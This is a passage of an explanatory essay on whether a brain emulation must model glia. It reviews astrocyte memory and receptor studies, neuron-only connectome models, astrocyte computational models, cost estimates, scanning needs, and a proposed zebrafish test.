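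For dopamine, the team traced the change to receptors on the astrocyte's surface. Tyramine lowers the level of the messenger molecule cAMP inside the cell, and the cell withdraws fewer dopamine receptors from its surface. A 30-second gap between tyramine and dopamine was too short for this to work, but responses began to appear with a gap of 60 seconds. Raising calcium through an artificial channel did not have the same effect, so a model that tracked only astrocyte calcium would miss the change. The responses to glutamate and acetylcholine changed faster, by some other mechanism.

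The change can reverse dopamine's effect. Dopamine normally reduced the activity of dopamine-producing neurons in the nerve cord. After treatment with a drug that keeps receptors on the cell surface, dopamine increased their activity instead, but not when the astrocytes lacked one type of dopamine receptor. Larvae whose astrocytes lacked that receptor crawled normally but took longer to right themselves after being rolled over. In cultured rat astrocytes, noradrenaline likewise made a previously ineffective dose of dopamine raise calcium.

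These astrocytes fail the simplest version of the replacement test because the effect of dopamine depends on what happened minutes earlier. A model could capture this with a second slow variable for the number of dopamine receptors available on the cell surface. Tyramine from neurons controls that number, so the model could calculate it from neural activity over the previous few minutes. Guttenplan and colleagues suggest that an astrocyte might adjust its sensitivity separately in different parts of its territory, which would let it respond to some synapses and not others. They could not test this because their experiments bathed the whole tissue in transmitter.

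Marc Freeman, who led the fly research, argues in Quanta Magazine's *Once Thought To Support Neurons, Astrocytes Turn Out To Be in Charge* (2026) that neurons' firing can change dramatically while their connections stay the same. This is a good objection to relying on a connectome alone, but it does not by itself show that an emulation must include astrocytes, because it would apply equally if noradrenaline acted directly on neurons.

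For all three animals, a wrong starting value of A would also matter little if A lasts only minutes, because an emulation could soon correct it from the activity of its own neurons. But a scan would have to capture a state that lasted for days, and research on memory has found some evidence of such states.

### Astrocytes tagged during learning

Neuroscientists use the word engram for a group of neurons that become active during learning, undergo lasting changes, and fire again during recall. Destroying the neurons recruited during fear learning can erase the memory, while activating them can make a mouse freeze in a place where it has never received a shock. Several laboratories have looked for similar groups of astrocytes, usually by tagging cells that switch on Fos, a gene that marks recent activity.

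Williamson, Kwon and colleagues (2024) tagged hippocampal astrocytes while mice learned to fear a chamber where they received shocks. The Transmitter's *Astrocytes star in memory storage, recall* reports that 10 to 20% of astrocytes in two parts of the hippocampus were tagged, but *Astrocyte-Mediated Plasticity* gives only 2 to 4%. According to *Recent optical approaches for anatomical and functional dissection of neuron–astrocyte circuitry*, the tagged cells had larger and longer calcium signals than usual. They also lay close to engram neurons. When the experimenters later activated the tagged astrocytes, the mice froze in a neutral chamber.

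The team also removed NFIA, a protein that controls genes, from the tagged astrocytes. The mice then failed to recall the associated fear but kept other memories, as Neuroscience News' *Astrocytes’ Role in Memory Storage and Recall Uncovered* describes. The neuronal engram still worked, which suggests that the neurons held the content of the memory and the astrocytes helped the mouse recall it. The freezing in the neutral chamber also fits this explanation, since activating the astrocytes made the engram neurons more active.

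Even so, a single slow variable for the whole hippocampus could not block one memory and spare others. A model would need to specify which astrocytes belong to the group. Modelers might be able to infer this from the positions of the engram neurons, but nobody has established how reliably those positions predict membership. Membership alone is probably too coarse to store the memory's details, since each astrocyte's branches reach about 100,000 synapses.

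*Are parts of the memory trace found in the ‘astroengram?’* (Brzostowicki, 2026) describes an experiment on reward memory by Marta Navarrete's group. Mice learned that a flash of light meant sugar water was available at two dispensers, and came to prefer one of them. The experimenters tagged astrocytes in the nucleus accumbens, a region that processes reward. Reactivating those astrocytes strengthened each mouse's existing preference, and silencing them made the mice divide their visits more evenly. Navarrete concludes that astrocytes are necessary and sufficient for memory. But astrocytes would pass both tests even if they only made engram neurons easier to activate and the neurons stored the entire memory.

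### A trace that lasts for days

*The astrocytic ensemble acts as a multiday trace to stabilize memory* (Dewa et al., 2025) compared astrocyte activity in learning and recall. The researchers gave mice three foot shocks in a chamber and tagged active astrocytes either straight afterwards or after the mice returned to the chamber a day later. Control mice received no shocks, or received shocks but stayed in their home cages the next day. A week later, the researchers counted tagged astrocytes in 677 regions covering about 81% of the brain.

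The astrocytes switched on Fos strongly during recall but not during the original learning, according to AlphaGalileo's *Astrocytes are superstars in the game of long-term memory*. This is hard to reconcile with the work of Williamson and colleagues, who tagged astrocytes after learning alone. The results may not conflict directly, because the two teams used different tagging methods and Williamson's team looked only at the hippocampus.

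Dewa and colleagues attribute the delay to a change in receptors. The shocks caused some astrocytes in the amygdala, a region important for fear, to make more noradrenaline receptors over the following day. When the mouse returned to the chamber, those astrocytes responded more strongly to noradrenaline arriving together with signals from engram neurons. Interfering with the astrocytes' signalling changed how stable and precise the memory was. *Beyond neurons* (Bakr and Salama, 2026) accordingly describes the astrocytes as stabilising recalled memories, which does not require them to store the memory's content.

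The raised receptor level is still the best evidence here that astrocytes hold a record of past events that a scan would need to capture. Two mice could have had the same neural activity for the past few minutes but have different astrocyte receptor levels, because only one received shocks the day before. If the shocked mouse's neurons carry no equivalent record, an emulation without the receptors would retain the memory but might not stabilise it normally at the next recall. A running emulation could update the receptor level with a rule that changes it slowly, but it would need the right starting value, at least for each group of astrocytes that changes together.

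Ciaran Murphy-Royal, a neuroscientist at the University of Montreal, objects that the calcium response in these astrocytes lasts no more than about two weeks, which may be too short for it to be part of a lifelong memory. This is evidence against permanent storage, but a temporary process could still help neurons form a lasting memory. Neuroscience News' *Astrocytes Actively Dictate Long-Term Memory Persistence* reports that mice whose astrocytes lacked the protein ankyrin-2 remembered normally soon after learning but poorly two weeks later.

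In *A hippocampal astrocytic sequence emerges during learning and memory*, Senne, Suthard and colleagues (2025) report that hippocampal astrocytes develop an ordered pattern of calcium activity as mice learn and remember a fear. This order could in principle carry information that a regional average would lose, such as how long ago something happened. But astrocytes respond to neurons, so the order might follow a sequence in the neurons. To distinguish these possibilities, researchers would need to change the order in the astrocytes without first changing it in the neurons.

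### Memory and sleep

Baylor College of Medicine's *Astrocytes directly regulate brain circuits involved in memory consolidation* describes an August 2026 experiment in *Neuron* in which Murali, Deneen and colleagues deleted a gene called Nfix from mature astrocytes throughout the brains of mice. Among the regions they examined, only astrocytes in the thalamic reticular nucleus, which helps to produce the brain's sleep rhythms, became smaller and less branched. The mice slept for roughly normal periods, but their brain rhythms during sleep changed, and they did worse on tests of working memory, object recognition and spatial memory.

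Without Nfix, these astrocytes made and released less GABA, a chemical that normally provides steady background inhibition of neurons. Restoring either of two proteins, one needed to make GABA and the other to release it, partly restored the neural signalling and the memory. The result supports a causal role for astrocytes, but the team did not tag cells belonging to a particular memory. A model could also represent steady inhibition with a fixed value or a slowly changing regional variable. The connection to sleep is uncertain too, because working memory holds information for only seconds, so a failure to consolidate memories overnight does not readily explain why working memory was worse.

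### The dispute over astrocytes in the engram

Researchers who found these effects disagree about what to call them. Steve Ramirez, who worked on the astrocyte sequence, thinks that astrocytes process their own aspects of memory, perhaps separately from neurons. Jun Nagai, whose laboratory ran the experiments by Dewa and colleagues, told Brzostowicki that it is too early to include astrocytes in the engram. Activating or destroying engram neurons can switch a memory on or off, Nagai argues, but no experiment has shown the same for astrocytes.

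Murphy-Royal raises a separate problem with the fear experiments. When his group reduced the receptors for adrenaline-like signals on amygdala astrocytes, mice wandered to the edge of a raised platform and peered over. If astrocytes control how afraid a mouse is, activating them could cause freezing without bringing back any particular memory. The experiment that blocked one fear memory and spared others suggests this isn't the whole explanation, as does the dispenser experiment, which did not depend on fear. A stronger test would be whether activating the astrocytes makes mice freeze only at a cue they have learned to fear.

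One proposed experiment would activate tagged astrocytes while silencing the engram neurons. If the mice still recalled the specific memory, this would be good evidence that something outside those neurons stores it. Murphy-Royal expects no recall, because the engram neurons drive the freezing. But a lack of recall would not rule out storage in astrocytes, since the stored information might need those neurons to affect behaviour.

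A more informative experiment would change the astrocytes briefly before recall, leave the neurons alone, and test whether the mouse forgets a specific detail, such as which chamber was dangerous. Current tools are poorly suited to this. Nagai's iβARK stays in the targeted cells permanently, so researchers cannot use it to tell when the cells' signalling matters, and activating one astrocyte may affect its neighbours through the channels that join them.

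## What a brain emulation would have to record and simulate

People who plan emulations still treat the need for glia as an open question. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) reviewed the field in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, seventeen years after the Roadmap. They list glia among the features whose importance "remains poorly understood", and they think only experiments and modelling together can show which features an emulation needs. Their criteria for a minimal brain emulation require diverse cell types, "possibly including non-neuronal cells", but they leave glia out of their estimates of computing needs.

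### What neuron-only models can do

The best practical argument for leaving glia out is that some models without them already work. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, modelled the adult fruit fly's brain from a connectome of about 127,400 neurons and 50 million synapses. Each model neuron adds up its inputs, gradually loses charge, and fires if its voltage reaches a threshold. The team took the number of synapses between neurons from the connectome and used earlier predictions of which neurons excite and which inhibit. They fitted only one number, the voltage change that a single synapse causes.

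They tested the model on the motor neuron that makes a fly extend its proboscis to feed. They activated 106 types of neuron in the model, then used light to activate the same types in real flies. Fourteen types caused extension in the flies. The model identified ten of these and wrongly predicted extension for one other type. It was right about 101 of the 106 types, or 95%, but predicting "no extension" every time would have been right 87% of the time, because most types have no effect. The wiring also mattered. With the real connection strengths, sugar-sensing neurons always activated the motor neuron in the model, but after the team shuffled the strengths, they did so in only one of 100 simulations.

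But these tests were unlikely to reveal a need for glia. Shiu and colleagues tested feeding and antennal grooming, two reflexes in which sensory neurons trigger a movement. Every neuron in the model is silent until stimulated, and nothing changes with experience, so the model responds to a tenth drop of sugar as it did to the first. It doesn't simulate arousal, sleep or learning, where the evidence that glia matter is strongest.

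O'Neill, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026), in *Astrocyte Biocomputing*, compare neurons to an orchestra and astrocytes to its conductor. If the comparison is right, a connectome of neurons alone omits a layer of regulation. There is good evidence that wiring diagrams omit something. Zanichelli and colleagues describe an experiment on the worm *C. elegans* that measured signals between 23,433 pairs of neurons. The signals often differed from what the wiring predicted, probably because neurons also release chemicals outside synapses. The fly model also missed a cell type called Usnea, which seems to rely on neuropeptides, chemical messengers that neurons make. These cases show that synapses aren't enough, but not that the missing part is glial.

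### Putting astrocytes into a model

Vedovati, Monosov and colleagues (2026), in *A neural-astrocyte architecture implements a hybrid automaton for evidence accumulation*, show one way to add such a layer. They trained a fast network, which represents neurons, to remember a point on a circle and then reach for a matching target. The correct target depends on a hidden context that lasts for 3 to 25 trials. A slow network, which represents astrocytes, updates once per trial. It receives only its last choice of context and whether a reward followed, and from these it selects one of four contexts for the next trial. The selected context then rescales the fast network's synapses:

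W = J ⊙ (11ᵀ + H diag(π) Hᵀ)

- J is a table of the original synaptic weights, with one entry for each pair of neurons.
- W is the table of weights that the fast network uses during the trial.
- ⊙ means that matching entries of two tables are multiplied together.
- 11ᵀ is a table of ones, which leaves the original weights unchanged when H is zero.
- π is a list of four numbers, with a one for the selected context and zeros for the others, and diag(π) puts that list on the diagonal of a table of zeros.
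- H has a row for each neuron and a column for each context, and Hᵀ is the same table with rows and columns swapped.

For the synapse from neuron j to neuron i in context c, this reduces to

Wᵢⱼ = Jᵢⱼ (1 + Hᵢc Hⱼc)

If H is 0.5 for one neuron and 0.4 for the other, the synapse becomes 20% stronger. If one of those values is negative, the synapse becomes 20% weaker. The model needs only one number per neuron for each context, and synapses can still change by different amounts without the astrocytes controlling each one separately. This puts the model between the modulator view and the fine-grained view.

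After training, the slow network kept its context while rewards continued and switched after one or more unrewarded trials, waiting longer to switch when rewards were less reliable. An emulation that copied only the fast network would get this behavior wrong, because the target the fast network reaches for depends on which context the slow network has selected.

The equations don't require the slow units to be astrocytes, though, and a group of slow neurons could do the same job. Vedovati and colleagues also report that a single network of the same size struggled to learn the task, which they attribute to its lack of separate timescales. But they trained their fast network on the correct answers, while the single network had to learn from rewards, and this might also explain why it struggled. The model is good evidence that astrocytes could select contexts this way, but it provides little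 evidence that they do.

Kozachkov, Slotine and Krotov (2023), in *Neuron-Astrocyte Associative Memory*, propose that astrocytes could store memories themselves. Their model has N neurons and N² synapses, each synapse with its own astrocyte branch. Calcium or some other molecule moves between the branches, and the network stores memories in the strengths of the links between them. The number of memories it can store is proportional to N³. The network has roughly N² neurons, synapses and branches in total, so the number of memories per part grows with N, whereas it stays constant in a comparable network without astrocytes.

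This comparison includes the parts but not the links between them. Reaching N³ memories requires every branch to connect with every other, which takes about N⁴ links. The team estimates that storing K memories of N bits each takes about K × N adjustable values, so astrocytes would provide more places to store information without storing it more compactly. If each branch connected to just a few neighbours, capacity would grow only in proportion to N. Real astrocytes may be closer to this second case, since calcium seems to spread mainly between neighbouring leaflets.

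Kozachkov and colleagues call memory storage in astrocytes a theoretical possibility and suggest testing it by hindering the movement of calcium inside the cells. Their model predicts that this would impair recall. The more modest theory that astrocytes help neurons retrieve memories predicts the same result, so the experiment could more easily count against storage in astrocytes than confirm it.

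### A rough estimate of the cost

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that emulating a mouse brain takes 15 to 30 KB of memory and 0.3 to 4 million operations a second per neuron. These figures include synapses but not glia or long-term learning. To illustrate what astrocytes might add, we can assume one astrocyte per neuron, with each astrocyte divided into compartments. Each compartment would have four changing values, such as its calcium level, stored in four bytes each. The computer would update every compartment ten times a second, using ten operations per update.

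An astrocyte simulated with 1,000 compartments adds 16 KB and 100,000 operations a second. Giving it a compartment for each of the roughly 100,000 synapses it can reach would take 1.6 MB and 10 million operations a second.

One astrocyte per neuron is probably too many. The cell counts discussed earlier suggest that humans have at most one for every three neurons, although O'Neill and colleagues say that astrocytes make up about half of all brain cells. Vedovati and colleagues use the one-to-three ratio in their model, so the table below also gives figures for it.

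The detailed estimate is still too high after this correction, because it implies more synapses than mouse cortex seems to have. The largest densely mapped piece, a cubic millimetre of visual cortex, contains about 120,000 neurons and 523 million detected synapses, or roughly 4,400 synapses per neuron. One compartment per synapse would then need about 70 KB per neuron, however many astrocytes share the synapses.

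| Part of the model | Memory per neuron | Operations per second per neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron and its synapses | 15–30 KB | 0.3–4 million |
| Astrocytes with 1,000 compartments, one per neuron | 16 KB | 0.1 million |
| Astrocytes with 1,000 compartments, one per three neurons | 5 KB | 0.03 million |
| Astrocytes with 100,000 compartments, one per neuron | 1.6 MB | 10 million |
| Astrocytes with 100,000 compartments, one per three neurons | 0.53 MB | 3.3 million |
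| One astrocyte compartment per detected synapse | 70 KB | 0.44 million |

On the last estimate, a fine-grained model of astrocytes would raise total memory to between three and six times the neuron-only amount. This is less than the factor of ten or more predicted in the Roadmap. The astrocyte model would also add little computation unless the neuron model were very simple. The Roadmap's rating of "minor" therefore seems reasonable for the memory and computation needed to run the model.

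Extra memory is more of a problem than the Roadmap assumed, because memory has grown more slowly than processing power. Zanichelli and colleagues compare a leading supercomputer from 2004 with one from 2024. Processing power grew about 42,400-fold, but memory only 540-fold. At that rate, memory takes about seven years to grow tenfold, compared with five years in the Roadmap, and about four to six years to grow three- to sixfold.

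An emulation would need far more storage if astrocytes held memories in the way that Kozachkov and colleagues propose. An astrocyte with 100,000 fully connected compartments would have 10 billion links, which would take 40 GB at four bytes per link, over a million times what a neuron needs.

### What a scan would have to capture

Measuring the glia is likely to be harder than simulating them. The measurements needed depend on which view is right:

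| View | What to record | What to simulate |
|---|---|---|
| Support | The strength of glutamate uptake and potassium buffering in each region or astrocyte territory | Fixed values in the neuron model |
| Modulator | Receptor levels, links between astrocytes, and any glial state that lasts for days | A few slow variables per region or group of astrocytes |
| Fine-grained | All of the above, plus the shape of each astrocyte, the synapses in each leaflet domain, and the location of the machinery for releasing transmitters | Calcium and transmitter release in many compartments per astrocyte |

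Shape is the easiest of these to record. The stains used in electron microscopy mark the membranes of all cells, so a scan made to map neurons also contains the astrocytes. Someone still has to trace the astrocytes' thin, irregular branches, which would add to the unfinished work of tracing neurons. By January 2025, people had checked and corrected the axons of only about 1,700 neurons in the cubic millimetre of mouse cortex.

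Electron microscopy reveals much less about which proteins are present. Expansion microscopy is more promising for this. Researchers embed tissue in a gel that swells, which lets an ordinary light microscope resolve much finer detail, and they can also label particular proteins. One version, LICONN, resolves details about 20 nanometres across and 50 nanometres deep. Its developers labelled connexin-43, a protein in the channels that join astrocytes, and so could map the links between them. Another team imaged more than 20 proteins in a single piece of mouse brain. Similar labels could show where astrocytes have noradrenaline receptors or the transporters that load glutamate into vesicles. Researchers would then have to work out how the amount of a protein relates to its effect, for example how much glutamate an astrocyte with a given amount of GLT-1 removes per second.

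A preserved brain does not retain its calcium signals, so capturing them would require recording from the living animal. Losing them probably wouldn't matter much, because an emulation could soon rebuild such short-lived states, unlike the receptor changes that follow fear learning.

Until we know whether an emulation must include glia, anyone scanning a brain has good reason to keep the raw images. A mouse brain scanned at 10 nanometres would fill about an exabyte (a million terabytes), so there will be pressure to compress the data. Zanichelli and colleagues cite a method that shrinks it up to 128-fold and still allows software to reconstruct the neurons. But that result covers only neurons, and the method might blur thin sheets of astrocytes that later prove necessary for an emulation.

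### Myelin and microglia

The other main types of glia matter more the longer an emulation has to run and learn. Myelin matters because it affects how long spikes take to travel. A spike moving at 5 metres per second takes 20 milliseconds to travel along a 10-centimetre axon. If extra myelin doubles the speed, the trip takes 10 milliseconds.

In a common model of learning, a synapse strengthens if the sending neuron's spike arrives shortly before the receiving neuron fires, and weakens if it arrives shortly after. Suppose the receiving neuron fires 15 milliseconds after the spike sets off. If the spike takes 20 milliseconds to arrive, the synapse weakens, but if it takes 10, the synapse strengthens. An emulation with the wrong delays could therefore learn the wrong things even if it started with the right memories.

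Simulating conduction delays takes little computation because each connection needs only one. Researchers could estimate the delays from a scan showing each axon's length, thickness and layers of myelin. Fixed delays are probably enough for an emulation that runs for a few minutes, but one that runs for months would also need the rule mentioned earlier for updating them.

Microglia help remove synapses. Leaving this out of an emulation would have little effect at first, but any steady imbalance between forming and removing synapses would accumulate. Suppose, for illustration, that a brain forms new synapses equal to 0.1% of its total each day and removes the same number. An emulation that formed synapses at that rate but never removed any would have 44% more after a year.

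An emulation could represent pruning by microglia with a rule that deletes weak or inactive synapses, and that might be enough for a healthy brain. Microglia would need their own variables if their position or their response to inflammation affected which synapses they removed. A model with fixed synapses would need neither the rule nor the variables, but it could not form lasting memories. Zanichelli and colleagues include the growth and pruning of connections in their criteria for a minimal emulation, so meeting those criteria would require at least a rule for removing synapses.

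### A test that could decide the question

The most direct test would be to build models of one small animal with and without glial variables, and see which predicts the animal better. The zebrafish larva is a good candidate. It has about 100,000 neurons and a transparent brain, and researchers have already recorded more than 70,000 neurons in a single larva for about two hours during nine tasks. In September 2025, Zanichelli and colleagues expected a connectome of that fish in about a year. Fluorescent sensors for noradrenaline and ATP also work in zebrafish. Researchers would mainly need to add a recording of calcium in the astroglia, made at the same time as the neuronal recording.

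A glial model might outperform a neuron-only model just because its slow variables give it a longer memory. A fairer test would also include a "history model", which has the same number of slow variables but calculates them from the neurons' past activity. If the history model did as well as the glial model, glia would have passed the replacement test, and an emulation could leave them out.

The team would fit all three models to some behaviours and test them on others, since a model with more variables nearly always fits the training data better. Futile swimming would be a good behaviour to save for testing. The test would have to cover several minutes. In ZAPBench, the existing benchmark for these recordings, models predict 30 seconds of activity from the previous 10, which is too short to include the run of failures that makes a fish give up.

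The next step would be to silence the astroglia, for example with the calcium pump that Chen and colleagues used, and test whether the glial model predicts what the fish does. A correct prediction would be good evidence that the model's glial variables represent causes rather than merely tracking the neurons. But silencing alone cannot show whether an emulation needs glia, since the fish could need its astroglia even if the history model predicted healthy fish perfectly. In that case, an emulation would need glia if it were meant for testing drugs that act on them, but not if it only had to reproduce a healthy fish.

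The result might not hold in other fish. In an early attempt to predict these recordings, training a model on two other larvae first did not improve its predictions, so the team would need to repeat the whole comparison in several animals. Larvae of this age also form only limited memories, so they are unsuitable for testing glial states that last for days. Adult fruit flies might be better for that. Their complete connectome has already been mapped, and researchers have recorded calcium in individual flies at intervals over seven days, though only from small numbers of neurons.
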